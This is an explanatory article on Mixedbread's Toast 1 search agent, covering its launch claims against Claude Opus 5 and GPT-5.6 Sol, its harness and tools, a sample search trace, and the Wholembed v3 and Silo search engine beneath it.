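# Toast 1, Mixedbread's search agent, and how it compares with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

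## What is Toast 1, and what does a search agent do?

Toast 1 is a search agent, a language model that searches collections of documents in several steps, reading the results of each step and deciding what to look for next. It returns the passages relevant to a question. Mixedbread, a company that builds search software for AI systems, released it on 13 August 2026. A person can ask it a question directly, or a larger AI model can use it to do the searching for a bigger task.

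When Mixedbread launched Toast 1, it claimed in *Introducing Toast 1* (2026) that the model offers "frontier search quality". According to the company, Toast 1 is up to 12 times faster and up to 10 times cheaper than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while "matching or outperforming" them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time, and both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol counted as frontier models in August 2026.

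"Up to" gives the best case rather than the usual one, and "matching or outperforming" does not commit the company to a win on any particular test. Later in the same post, Mixedbread more modestly puts Toast 1 "in the same league as GPT-5.6 Sol". It also gives the saving as 7 to 11 times against systems of similar quality, and the top of that range is slightly above the headline's maximum. The company says Toast 1 works with any search engine but performs best with Mixedbread's own.

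### Mixedbread before Toast 1

Aamir Shakir and Julius Lipp founded Mixedbread. The company's early *About Us* page traces the idea to their time at Google. According to NeuronFeed, a business directory and not a strong source, the company was founded in Berlin in 2023. Lipp was chief technology officer until his roles ended in 2025, according to the company profile published with *How we taught agents to use good retrieval* (2026), a conference talk by Lichtenberg and Shakir.

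Mixedbread's early products were components for other people's search systems. They included embedding models, which turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They also included rerankers, which re-sort a list of candidate passages by relevance. Mixedbread gave many of these models away, and in *Retrieving the right context* it reports more than 50 million downloads. In *Our Research Vision, Part 1* (2025), it says its embedding model accounted for almost 3% of the previous year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models.

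Mixedbread Search is the company's paid product. Customers upload text, PDFs, images, audio or video and query them through an API (an interface for other programs), paying a subscription plus usage charges. By January 2026, the company was reporting more than a billion indexed documents, according to the profile accompanying Lichtenberg and Shakir's talk. Toast 1 works out which queries to send to Mixedbread Search.

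### Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Their makers charge by the million tokens, and charge more for output than for input. On the day Toast 1 came out, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost nearly the same.

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maker | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| General release | 24 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
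| Input, per million tokens | $5 | $5 |
| Output, per million tokens | $25 | $30 |
| Place in the maker's range | Below Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Flagship, above Terra and Luna |

Opus 5 was twenty days old at the time and was not Anthropic's top model. Forlini (2026) reported its release for *Fortune* in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes it as close to Claude Fable 5 in intelligence "at half the price", but behind another model, Mythos 5, in cybersecurity and biology. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was a scaled-down version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not made public. Opus 5 was still a strong model to compare against. On the day of its release, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it topped the independent tester Artificial Analysis's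 ranking, ahead of Fable 5.

Sol was the flagship of the GPT‑5.6 family, which also includes Terra, a mid-priced model, and Luna, the cheapest. On 26 June, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was first giving Sol to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. It opened Sol to everyone two weeks later with *GPT‑5.6* (2026). On 30 July, in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20% but left Sol's unchanged.

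On 21 August, eight days after Toast 1's launch, OpenAI cut Sol's price to $4 for input and $20 for output. This promotional rate will last until at least 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). Mixedbread's price claim used the older rate. Anthropic has since released Opus 5's successor, *Claude Opus 5.5*, also at $4 and $20.

Both models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. OpenAI's reference page for GPT-5.6 Sol lists six levels, from none to max, with medium as the default. Mixedbread's launch comparison stops at high, two levels below max, so the claim covers only Sol's four lowest settings.

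### Why a large model should not do all its own searching

A model's knowledge stops at the date its training data ends, which for Sol is 16 February 2026. The training data would not ordinarily include a law firm's files or a manufacturer's invoices, even those from before that date. Making models bigger does not help much with this. Mixedbread gives the examples of shop catalogues that change daily and financial reports that come out weekly. It compares the model to an accountant, who is expected to be able to find any invoice from the past four years but not to remember them all.

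Finding documents is also a different skill from reasoning about them. Lichtenberg and Shakir observe that a model may answer a hard legal or financial question when given the right documents, but fail to find those documents itself. Researchers can measure the loss by running a test twice, once with the correct evidence supplied and once with the model doing its own search. Mixedbread's *Closing the Oracle Gap for Your Agents* calls the score with the correct evidence the "oracle" and treats the gap between the two scores as the most important number.

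Most of the cost of a long search comes from reading. The results of each search are added to the model's context, the text it has in front of it while it works, and the model must process the whole context again at the next step. In a sample run that Mixedbread published, Toast 1 read 102,536 tokens and wrote 1,248 to answer one question about employment in two industries. At Opus 5's list prices, those tokens would cost about 54 cents, including 51 cents for input. This is a rough estimate, because Opus 5 would have searched differently and providers give a large discount on text that a model has recently processed (90% for Sol). Still, the high proportion of input explains why a company might want a cheaper model to do the reading.

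A crowded context can also hurt quality. Mixedbread's developer guide, *Build Your Own Harness*, recommends filtering out passages the agent has already seen to reduce "context rot", the decline in a model's work as stale or irrelevant text builds up in its context.

### Three ways to look something up

Search engines of this kind split documents into chunks, short passages of perhaps a few paragraphs, and store and return those instead of whole documents. A search returns the chunks that fit best, and how fit is judged depends on the method. One example question in Mixedbread's sample code is whether the MSA (a master services agreement, the standing contract between two firms) allows assignment on a change of control.

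Semantic search compares meanings. An embedding model turns the question and every chunk into vectors, and the engine returns the chunks whose vectors lie closest to the question's. It can find a clause about "transferring rights after a merger" though the clause shares hardly a word with the question. (Mixedbread's engine uses a finer variant, late interaction, which keeps many vectors per document.)

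Keyword search looks for the query's words in each chunk, usually with a formula called BM25. It scores a chunk higher for containing those words, especially rare ones, and adjusts for length. BM25 doesn't account for meaning, so it would probably miss the merger clause. But it works well for names, product codes and specialist terms, and is still widely used. Mixedbread's *Research* lists a paper in which the company's own staff tried to improve it.

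Grep, named after the Unix command, finds chunks that contain an exact string, such as "Section 14.2", or match a pattern of characters. It does not rank them by meaning or word rarity. Exact matching is useful late in a search, when the agent already has a specific figure or phrase to confirm.

### From a single search to an agent

The simplest way to connect a model to documents is one-shot retrieval. A program searches once with the user's question and pastes the top few chunks into the model's context, and the model answers from them. This is quick and cheap, and enough for many questions. Mistral's *Agentic Search* points out that it fails when the answer is not in the first chunk returned.

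A search agent searches in rounds, using what it finds in one round to write the queries for the next. Suppose someone asks which of a company's suppliers had product recalls in 2023. The answer may not be in any single passage. One document might list the suppliers, others might report recalls by brand name, and a subsidiary may have issued one of the notices under a name that isn't in the question. The agent would look up the suppliers first and then search for each one, as a person would.

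A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, the program that supplies its tools, to run these searches. To search, the model writes the name of a tool and a query. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model submits its findings or the harness reaches its limit on rounds. Any capable model can be used in this loop, including Opus 5 and Sol, so they can be compared with Toast 1.

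Toast 1 can do this work as a standalone agent or as a subagent, a model to which a main model hands one part of a task. As a standalone agent, it takes one request from a developer, runs the loop on Mixedbread's servers and returns a plain-text answer, as Mixedbread's *Hosted Tools* describes. As a subagent, it might help Sol draft a memo that needs relevant precedents. Sol passes the question to Toast 1, which searches in its own context and returns a short ranked list of chunks. The dead ends and duplicates never enter Sol's context, so the developer doesn't pay Sol's rates for them. But Sol then depends on Toast 1's search, because the list gives no indication of any precedent that Toast 1 missed.

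For this role, Mixedbread's guide recommends Toast 1 as a substitute for GPT-5.6 Luna or Terra, or for Claude Haiku or Sonnet. These models cost less than Opus 5 and Sol, so a developer who already uses one of them for look-ups will save much less by switching to Toast 1 than the headline comparison with Opus 5 and Sol suggests.

### How to score a search

Recall is the share of all relevant items that a search finds. If a collection holds four relevant passages and the agent returns three of them, recall is 0.75. The order of the results doesn't affect recall.

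Order does count in nDCG@10, the score that Mixedbread uses in its launch comparison. The letters stand for normalised discounted cumulative gain, and the 10 means that only the first ten results matter. Each relevant item earns credit, and the credit shrinks the further down the list it stands:

DCG@10 = sum, over ranks i = 1 to 10, of relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / (DCG@10 of the best possible ranking)

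Here relᵢ is the relevance of the item at rank i, which in the simplest case is 1 if the item is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The division puts every query on the same scale, from 0 to 1. Suppose a collection holds two relevant items and the agent ranks them first and third. They contribute 1 and 0.5. The best possible ranking would put them first and second, where they would contribute 1 and 0.631, so the score is (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.631) = 0.92.

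Because of the discount, an agent that ranks one of the two items first and misses the other scores 0.61, while an agent that finds both but ranks them ninth and tenth scores 0.36. This scoring suits a person who reads only the first few results. A language model that reads all ten passages can make up for a poor order but not for a missing passage, so recall is often the better measure for a subagent. Mixedbread's tables comparing Toast 1 with Opus 5 and Sol as searchers give nDCG@10 without recall, so two systems with equal scores may have found different amounts of the evidence.

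## How does Toast 1 carry out a search?

Toast 1 searches inside a harness that Mixedbread built for it. The harness is open source, in a repository named toast-harness, so developers can run it on their own machines and adapt it. Mixedbread also runs it on its servers in two forms. Agentic Search returns a ranked list of chunks in the same format as an ordinary search, according to Mixedbread's *Agentic Search with Toast 1*. Hosted tools return a written answer, and according to Mixedbread's *Changelog* they use the same tool definitions, defaults and rules for shortening long results as the open-source code. The three versions differ mainly in how long they let the agent search.

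### The search loop

One of Mixedbread's examples is a request to compare a company's revenue, headcount and churn (the rate at which it loses customers) from 2020 to 2025. Agentic Search would handle it as follows:

1. The harness searches with the request exactly as the user wrote it. At the same time it collects the metadata, which are labels on the documents such as the year or the type of document.
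2. Toast 1 reads the results and splits the request into parts. It might look for revenue, headcount and churn separately, and it can write up to eight tool calls at once.
3. The harness runs those calls in parallel and adds the results to the agent's context, leaving out chunks that the agent has already seen.
4. Toast 1 reads the new chunks, then either writes another batch of calls or decides that it has enough.
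5. Toast 1 submits a ranked list of the chunks it considers relevant. If it stops without submitting one, the harness makes it produce a ranking.

The first search ensures that the user's own wording contributes some results, even if the agent's later queries differ from it. According to Lichtenberg and Shakir, it also lets the agent learn the collection's vocabulary before writing any queries. For example, a company's reports might use "attrition" where the user wrote "churn", and the agent could then search for both.

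Lichtenberg and Shakir's talk describes the agent before its release, when it split a request into at most four queries. Before writing a query, it had to state what evidence it needed. This rule is meant to stop the agent from guessing words a document might contain, a habit the speakers attribute partly to models' experience of searching code. Toast 1 therefore writes its semantic queries as full sentences, which Mixedbread also rewarded in training.

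### The tools

Toast 1 can search by meaning, exact text or metadata, and it has other tools for managing what it has found. The limits below are those of the hosted tools, except the one for overview_search, which comes from Lichtenberg and Shakir's talk.

| Tool | What it does | Limit per call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| search_corpus | Searches by meaning, using a question in plain language | 5 chunks, each cut to about 2,000 tokens |
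| overview_search | Returns summaries of many chunks in place of their full text | 50 chunks |
| grep | Finds exact text or a pattern of characters | 10 chunks, with about 100 tokens around each match |
| filter_chunks | Lists chunks by metadata and can sort them by a number, such as a year | 30 chunks |
| inspect_metadata | Lists the metadata fields and some of their values | 8 values per field |
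| get_chunks | Fetches chunks that the agent has already seen | 20 chunks, each up to about 8,000 tokens |
| prune_context | Removes results from the agent's context | None given |
| submit_ranking | Ends the search with a ranked and scored list | None given |

Toast 1 used overview_search in the sample run Mixedbread published at launch, but the company's current list of hosted tools does not include it.

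A full set of search_corpus results can take up 10,000 tokens, while ten grep results with one match each take up about 1,000. The agent can therefore use grep to check whether a name or figure appears anywhere without reading much text. It can then use get_chunks to read more of a promising passage. This is useful for long pages, because Mixedbread's search engine usually turns each page of a PDF into one chunk, as Mixedbread's *Concepts* explains, and search_corpus may cut off the end of a dense page.

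Developers cannot change how many results the hosted tools return. Mixedbread fixes those numbers at the values it used in training. Prime Intellect, whose software Mixedbread used for that training, confirms in its case study *How Mixedbread Used Prime-RL to Beat Frontier Models in Deep Search* that Toast 1 learned to search in Mixedbread's own harness.

In Agentic Search, developers can guide the search with up to 5,000 characters of instructions, for instance to prefer original documents over summaries. They can also restrict the search with filters, such as one that admits only contracts from 2024. The hosted search_corpus tool applies these filters without notifying the model, so if a developer sets the wrong year, the agent may conclude that the evidence doesn't exist when the filter has excluded it.

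### A sample search on retail and healthcare jobs

Mixedbread published a trace of a sample run, which logs each step and its timing. The user asked how the employment rate in retail had changed compared with healthcare. Toast 1 finished in three rounds, which took 5.33 seconds.

| Seconds | Who acted | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00–0.16 | Harness | Searched with the user's question, which gave 5 chunks, and found no metadata |
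| 0.16–1.16 | Toast 1 | Noted that the chunks discussed changes in skills, not employment, and wrote 5 calls |
| 1.16–1.61 | Harness | Ran 3 semantic searches, a grep and an overview search |
| 1.62–3.12 | Toast 1 | Noted that healthcare employment rose while retail was flat or slightly down, and wrote 5 more calls to check the figures |
| 3.12–3.31 | Harness | Ran 3 semantic searches and a grep, and fetched 5 earlier chunks again |
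| 3.32–5.33 | Toast 1 | Decided that the evidence was sufficient and ranked 7 chunks |

The second batch of queries is much more specific than the first. Toast 1 began by asking in general terms how employment had changed in the two sectors. It then asked about the United States and Western Europe, and about the years 2000 to 2016. The user hadn't mentioned these places or dates, so Toast 1 must have found them in the documents. Its second grep included the 2016 employment figures in millions (16.6, 15.7, 20.1 and 19.1) to confirm them in the text.

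The trace also suggests that Toast 1 was close to exhausting what its search wordings could find. In the first batch, the three semantic searches returned 15 new chunks and skipped 23 duplicates. In the second, they again returned 15 new chunks but skipped 49 duplicates, so most of what they matched was material the agent had already retrieved. It could still have missed a relevant passage that used quite different words.

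Along with its ranking, Toast 1 submitted a note with these figures, in millions of full-time equivalents (part-time jobs count as fractions of a full-time one):

| | 2000 | 2016 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US retail | 15.6 | 16.6 | +6.4% |
| Western European retail | 17.0 | 15.7 | −7.6% |
| US healthcare | 16.4 | 20.1 | +22.6% |
| Western European healthcare | 15.1 | 19.1 | +26.5% |

Toast 1's arithmetic is correct, but its description is inconsistent. Just before computing the 6.4% rise, it called US retail employment "essentially flat". That is a defensible description of the yearly pace, since 6.4% over 16 years is about 0.4% a year. But in the same sentence, it wrote that retail employment "fell" in Western Europe, where the change was only slightly larger.

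The question asked about an employment rate, which is normally the share of people who have jobs, but the chart gives the number of jobs in each sector. Toast 1 answered with changes in the number of jobs. The user may well have meant this, but a careful human researcher would probably have pointed out the difference, which Toast 1 did not do.

These faults matter less when Toast 1 works as a subagent, because the main model receives the seven chunks, including the chart, and can describe the figures itself. A person who asked Toast 1 for a written answer would be relying on Toast 1's reading of the figures.

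### Thirteen tool calls and three model steps

Only 13 of the 16 entries in the trace are tool calls, although Mixedbread captions it "16 tool calls across 3 rounds". The other three are steps in which the model read its results and wrote its next calls. The harness made two of the 13 calls automatically at the start, and Toast 1 chose the other 11, including the final submit_ranking.

The inflated number seems to come from how Mixedbread's software keeps its logs. In Mixedbread's *Search Chunks*, a "tool_call" event can mark a retrieval step, a metadata step or a "generation" step, in which the model writes text. A sample record in the company's API reference also lists the model's turns as tool calls named "generation". According to Mixedbread's *Trace Export*, the company does separate model turns from tool calls when it sends traces to outside monitoring software.

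The three model steps in the published trace are labelled "thinking", although Mixedbread's developer guide states that Toast 1 has thinking disabled. Thinking in the guide's sense is a separate passage of reasoning that a model writes before its reply, often at length and often hidden from the user. Mixedbread's *Chat Completions* explains that Toast 1 has no channel for such a passage and always reports zero reasoning tokens. Mixedbread also trained the model without thinking, and keeps thinking off to shorten the wait.

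"Thinking" is most likely just a display label for an ordinary model turn. Each of the three entries contains a few sentences about what the agent has found and what it will look for next. In the web version of the announcement, Mixedbread calls this text the agent's "plan". The text also fits the rule Lichtenberg and Shakir describe, that the agent states the evidence it needs before it writes a query.

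The token count also suggests that Toast 1 does not do long hidden reasoning. It wrote only 1,248 tokens in the whole run, including three plans, ten search or fetch calls, and the final ranking with its note. Mixedbread does not explain the label, so this is an inference. Toast 1 does reason a little, but briefly and in its visible output.

### Why parallel calls cut the waiting time

When the harness runs five searches at once, the agent waits only for the slowest. In the sample run, the first batch of five took about 0.45 seconds and the second about 0.18. Based on the logged durations, running the calls one after another would have taken about 3.1 seconds instead of 0.6. The true saving was probably smaller, because the log may give each call the time of the whole batch. All the calls in a batch have almost the same recorded duration, even though they used different tools.

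Parallel calls save more time by reducing the number of model turns. Toast 1's three turns took 4.5 of the 5.33 seconds, while the tools took about 0.8. An agent that made the same ten calls one at a time would have needed ten turns before its final ranking instead of two. The shortest turn in the run took about a second, so the eight extra turns could have added up to eight seconds, though turns that write a single call would be somewhat quicker. The model would also have had to process its growing context eight more times, which would have cost more.

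One slow tool can undo much of this benefit. For example, if a developer connects Toast 1 to both Mixedbread's search engine and a company database that takes four seconds to reply, every batch that includes the database will take at least four seconds. The tools must also be able to run at the same time without interfering with one another.

Parallel searching wastes some effort because the agent writes all the queries in a batch before it sees any results. In the first batch of the sample run, one query nearly repeated the user's question, which the harness had already searched for, so the harness skipped 14 duplicates. For a broader query about which sectors had gained or lost jobs, it skipped only two. The harness still returns five new chunks for each query, so even the redundant one added new passages to the agent's context, though perhaps not the most useful ones.

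### Keeping the context within its limit

Toast 1 can hold 131,072 tokens in its context. Mixedbread's *Models* specifies that this includes the instructions, tool definitions, search results and the agent's own output, which is limited to 4,096 tokens per turn by default. The sample run's 102,536 prompt tokens are probably a sum over all three turns, as in the sample record in Mixedbread's API reference. If so, Toast 1 read an average of about 34,000 tokens per turn, well below the limit.

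Other searches could fill the context much faster. Eight search_corpus calls that each returned five maximum-length chunks would add 80,000 tokens in one round, and a second such round would not fit. A single get_chunks call for 20 very long chunks could return 160,000 tokens, which is more than the context can hold. Real chunks are often much shorter than the maximum, but an agent that reads long documents still needs a way to free up space in its context.

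As Toast 1 approaches its context limit, it calls prune_context to remove chunks it classifies as irrelevant, and it keeps the remaining chunks word for word. Many other agents instead use a model to summarise the conversation so far and continue from the summary. Pruning has a clear advantage for a search agent, because a summary might drop or alter the one figure or clause that answers the question. Mixedbread, however, says it uses pruning because it has optimised its servers for it.

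Other developers of search agents have made similar choices. Chroma, a search-database company, trained its agent Context-1 to discard irrelevant results as its context fills. T-Tech's paper *T-Search*, which presents an open search agent, favours a method that keeps the decisive chunk of text intact while holding the total length steady.

Toast 1 may prune a chunk that it later needs. For example, it might discard a notice from an unfamiliar company and then learn that the company is a subsidiary of the one it is investigating. It could not then easily read the notice again. In the hosted version, get_chunks returns an error for a pruned chunk. Searching again with search_corpus or grep returns only a short reference to any chunk the agent has already seen.

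Agentic Search includes pruning, but developers using hosted tools or a custom harness have to turn it on, an option Mixedbread added after the launch. In a hosted run, each pruning call counts toward the agent's call limit, leaving fewer calls for searching. In a custom harness without pruning, the developer must keep the context short enough by other means, because Mixedbread's server rejects requests that are too long instead of truncating them.

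### Three ways to end a run

Mixedbread trained Toast 1 to finish in three ways, and developers choose the one that suits their application.

Toast 1 ends a search in toast-harness by default with a ranking alone. It returns the identifiers of the relevant chunks, a relevance score for each and a short explanation of the order. Another model or a person then works out the answer, so this output suits a subagent.

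When it returns both a ranking and an answer, Toast 1 adds its own written reply to the same list, and the main model or the user can check that reply against the chunks. Mixedbread suggests instructing the agent to give its best answer "even when uncertain", but also to say when the evidence is insufficient. These two instructions are in tension, and Toast 1 has to judge which applies.

When the output is a plain-text answer, Toast 1 replies to the question, and the harness ends the run at the first reply without a tool call. Hosted tools always work this way, and developers can ask for citations that link parts of the answer to particular chunks. The server removes any citation to evidence that no tool returned. This prevents invented sources, but a cited passage may still not support the claim beside it.

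When the agent runs out of rounds or calls, the harness sends Toast 1 a message to stop searching and finish with what it has. In a hosted run, the model gets this message once. If it still doesn't answer, the server marks the run as incomplete and returns whatever text the model has produced. Agentic Search forces a final ranking, so it always returns a result, even if the agent hasn't found everything it was looking for.

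By default, Agentic Search returns only the chunks that Toast 1 selects as relevant, however few or many. Developers can also choose a stricter setting that makes the agent fill the list to a requested length. If they request ten chunks and only six are relevant, the agent adds four weaker ones from those it has retrieved.

### What a fixed number of rounds may miss

All three versions of the loop allow up to eight tool calls in a round, but they stop the agent at different points.

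| Version | Default limit | Usual result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| toast-harness | 4 rounds | Ranked list |
| Agentic Search | 3 rounds, including the final ranking | Ranked list |
| Hosted tools | 16 calls in total | Written answer |

A limit on rounds restricts how many times the agent can use what it finds to guide another search. In the earlier example of finding which of a company's suppliers had product recalls in 2023, the first automatic search in Agentic Search might find a list of 12 suppliers. Toast 1 could search for eight of them in its first round and the other four in its second. If it learned in the second round that one of those four sells its goods through a subsidiary, it would have no round left to look for the subsidiary's recalls and would have to submit its ranking without them.

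Parallel calls cannot solve this problem, because the agent can't search for the subsidiary until it knows the name. The sample run needed few searches that depended on earlier results, because one set of charts happened to hold all the figures. It used all three rounds that Agentic Search now allows, but by then Toast 1 had concluded that it had enough evidence.

A failed tool call can also use up a round. Mixedbread recommends that the harness return a description of the error, such as a date in the wrong format, so that the agent can correct it. Mixedbread trained Toast 1 to recover this way, but the agent can retry only in the next round. In Agentic Search, an error in the second round would leave no chance to repeat the search.

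Hosted tools handle long chains of searches better because they limit the number of calls instead of the number of rounds. Toast 1 could use its 16 calls in two rounds of eight, or run 16 searches in sequence, each building on the last. The sequence would be slower and leave fewer calls for checking several possibilities at each step.

Developers who run their own harness can raise the four-round limit, which Mixedbread calls a "soft recommendation". The company says Toast 1 can easily manage 8, 12 or more rounds. At the pace of the sample run, each extra round would add roughly one to two seconds, plus the time for the search itself. The extra time would often be worthwhile for a question whose answer depends on a chain of documents, such as who owns a supplier.

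## What search engine does it run on, and does it need that engine?

Toast 1 runs on Mixedbread Search, which pairs an embedding model, Wholembed v3, with an index, Silo. It can also call other search engines, but Mixedbread has not published results for it with any of them. The engine matters because an agent can only rank what its engine returns. In tests of other agents, changing only the engine moved the share of correct answers by more than 20 percentage points.

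### What a single vector loses

Most semantic search engines store one vector per chunk. Hugging Face's *Multi-Vector (Late Interaction) Embedding Models with Sentence Transformers* (2026) illustrates the weakness with a search for a "green sofa with wooden legs and rounded cushions". One vector has to blend all these requirements, so a green sofa with the wrong legs can be very close to the query. Product codes, surnames and single clauses in long passages are also easy to lose, because they share the vector with everything else in the text.

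There is a mathematical limit too. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions (numbers per vector) an engine needs if some query is to retrieve each possible set of k documents from a collection of n. They proved this lower bound on the number of dimensions, d:

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of sets of k documents, and 2γ is the smallest gap in similarity between the documents in a set and all the others. The proof counts query vectors. Each set needs its own query vector, these vectors must lie a minimum distance apart, and only a limited number of them fit into d dimensions.

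With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for sets of two and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Most web-scale engines use fewer than 1,000 dimensions. Real models need more than the bound. When the researchers tuned vectors directly on the correct answers, which no working search engine could do, they needed more than 18 dimensions to retrieve every pair from 100 documents, compared with a bound of 4.

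Users will never ask for most of these sets, so an engine can be useful without meeting the bound. But search agents tend to write queries that combine several conditions, and such queries can call for unusual sets of documents.

### Late interaction and MaxSim

Late interaction avoids squeezing a text into one vector. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, introduced the method, which in its original form keeps a vector for nearly every token. Their model processes queries and documents separately, so an engine can compute the document vectors in advance. The query and the document "interact" only at the end, when the engine scores them with a formula called MaxSim:

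MaxSim(Q, D) = sum, over query vectors qᵢ, of the largest qᵢ · dⱼ among the document vectors dⱼ

The product qᵢ · dⱼ measures how similar two vectors are, with a maximum of 1. For each query vector, the engine finds the best match in the document, then adds up the scores of these best matches.

Suppose a query has two vectors, for "retail" and "2016". One passage is about jobs in shops in 2016 and another is about retail jobs in 2006. With made-up similarities, the scores would be:

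| Query vector | Passage A: "shops", "jobs", "2016" | Passage B: "retail", "jobs", "2006" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "retail" | **0.8**, 0.3, 0.1 | **0.9**, 0.3, 0.1 |
| "2016" | 0.1, 0.1, **0.9** | 0.1, 0.1, **0.6** |
| MaxSim | 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 |

Passage A ranks higher because it has the right year, even though it doesn't contain the word "retail". A single vector for each passage might have made 2006 and 2016 harder to tell apart.

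Each token's vector also reflects the words around it, so the match doesn't have to be literal. In one of Hugging Face's examples, "live" in "Where do penguins live?" matches "inhabit" in "Penguins inhabit Antarctica" with a similarity of 0.94.

Late interaction has its own problems, including poor handling of instructions and the amount of storage its many vectors need, according to *LIR* (Clavié, Li and colleagues, 2025), a workshop proposal whose first two authors work at Mixedbread.

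### Wholembed v3

Mixedbread released Wholembed v3 in March 2026. It maps text, images, audio and video into one shared vector space, so a written question can match a chart or a moment in a video. For PDFs and slides, the model works from a picture of each page, which preserves tables and layout. A separate process extracts the text for language models to read.

*Inside Mixedbread* (Mixedbread, 2026) explains that Wholembed assigns vectors by estimating how much information an input contains, rather than simply keeping one vector per token. A simple photo of a cat may get a few vectors, while a complex slide deck may get thousands.

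Mixedbread's *Beyond the Limit* compares the model with single-vector models from Google, Voyage, Cohere and OpenAI. The best of these single-vector models on each test appears below.

| Test | Measure | Wholembed v3 | Best single-vector rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIMIT | Recall in the first 100 results | 98.0% | 8.95% (Voyage) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Correct answers by a Gemini 3 Flash agent | 64.8% | 61.6% (Voyage) |
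| ViDoRe V3, as text | nDCG@10 × 100 | 62.3 | 61.6 (Voyage) |
| ViDoRe V3, as page images | nDCG@10 × 100 | 64.2 | 57.7 (Voyage) |
| MSR-VTT, web videos | nDCG@10 × 100 | 64.4 | 67.6 (Google) |

LIMIT accounts for by far the largest difference, but Weller and colleagues designed it to expose the weakness of single vectors. It consists of questions such as "Who likes apples?" and documents that list what people like. BM25 also does well on it, with 93.6% recall. Wholembed leads Voyage by less than a point on ordinary text documents and loses to Google's model on web videos. Its advantage is clearer on page images, which matter for scanned reports and financial tables.

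Mixedbread's main goals while developing Wholembed were to do well on two benchmarks, LIMIT and BrowseComp-Plus. The company says it did not test any unfinished version on them, to avoid tailoring the model to their questions.

### How Silo searches billions of documents

MaxSim takes far more computation than comparing two single vectors. Scoring a query with 16 vectors against a document with 256 takes 4,096 comparisons, so scoring a million such documents would take about 4 billion.

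Silo avoids most of this work by searching in two stages. It first uses a fast approximate search and any metadata filters to narrow a collection of possibly billions of documents to about a thousand candidates. It then scores only those candidates with MaxSim, so a relevant document that the approximate search misses is never scored.

The quality of the approximate search therefore matters, but Mixedbread says little about it. An older changelog entry describes a first stage that used single vectors, the method whose limits late interaction is meant to overcome. The company's 2026 account of Silo mentions only "approximate searches".

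Silo keeps all its vectors in cheap cloud storage and copies those in active use to faster drives. Mixedbread says the median search takes about 50 milliseconds when the vectors are already on the faster drives. Its more recent *Make your agents work on your data* gives a figure of about 80 milliseconds. The semantic searches in Toast 1's sample run took between 160 and 445 milliseconds, though most ran in parallel with other calls.

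### Compressing the vectors

Storing many vectors per document also takes a lot of space. Mixedbread's *Asymmetric Quantization* gives the example of a document with 786 vectors of 128 numbers each. At the usual 32 bits per number, they take up 393 KiB, about 33 times as much as a single vector of 3,072 numbers.

Silo keeps only the sign of each number in a document vector, plus or minus, which takes one bit. This cuts the document to 12.28 KiB. The query vectors keep 8 bits per number, because the engine doesn't store them and gains little by shrinking them further. Mixedbread tested four combinations on its internal benchmarks:

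| Bits per number, query | Bits per number, document | nDCG@10 × 100 | Storage per document | Time to score 1,000 documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 32 | 90.26 | 393 KiB | 14.20 ms |
| 8 | 8 | 90.27 | 98.25 KiB | 4.44 ms |
| 8 | 1 | 89.65 | 12.28 KiB | 3.71 ms |
| 1 | 1 | 83.06 | 12.28 KiB | 3.32 ms |

Compressing the documents to one bit costs 0.61 points of quality. Compressing the query as well costs another 6.59 points and saves no storage.

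One-bit documents are also quick to score. The engine adds the query numbers that line up with a plus sign in the document, doubles the result and subtracts the sum of all the query numbers. For a query vector (3, −1, 2) and document signs (+, −, +), this gives 2 × (3 + 2) − 4 = 6, the same as multiplying each pair and adding the products.

Silo holds vectors for more than 2.5 billion documents. If each were the size of Mixedbread's example document, compression would reduce the raw vectors from about 1,000 terabytes to 31.

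Mixedbread points out that the compressed document takes only about 2% more space than an uncompressed single vector. But single vectors can be compressed too. At 8 bits per number, the same vector takes 3 KiB, a quarter of the late-interaction document's size. Other late-interaction models might lose more quality at one bit per number than Wholembed v3, which Mixedbread trained with this compression in mind.

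### The oracle gap

The oracle gap is the difference between an agent's score when it is given the right documents (the oracle score) and its score when it must find them. In March 2026, five months before Toast 1 came out, Mixedbread published results for other companies' models and agents using Mixedbread Search, so these results measure the engine without Toast 1. Codex, in the last row, is OpenAI's coding agent.

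| Test | Agent | With another search method | With Mixedbread Search | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5, able to open full documents | 87.59% (Reason-ModernColBERT) | 90.48% | 93.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5, standard harness | 79.52% (Reason-ModernColBERT) | 80.00% | 93.5% |
| MADQA | Gemini 3 Pro, one search only | 78.6% (Google File Search) | 88.2% | 99.4% |
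| OfficeQA Pro | Codex, high reasoning effort | 56.39% (Codex's own file tools) | 64.42% | 65.41% |

BrowseComp-Plus has 830 research questions and about 100,000 web documents to search. GPT-5 came within about 3 points of the oracle with Mixedbread Search and within 5.9 points with Reason-ModernColBERT, a small open late-interaction model from the AI company LightOn. GPT-5 also needed fewer tool calls with Mixedbread Search, 11.5 compared with 13.3, according to Mixedbread's evaluation results.

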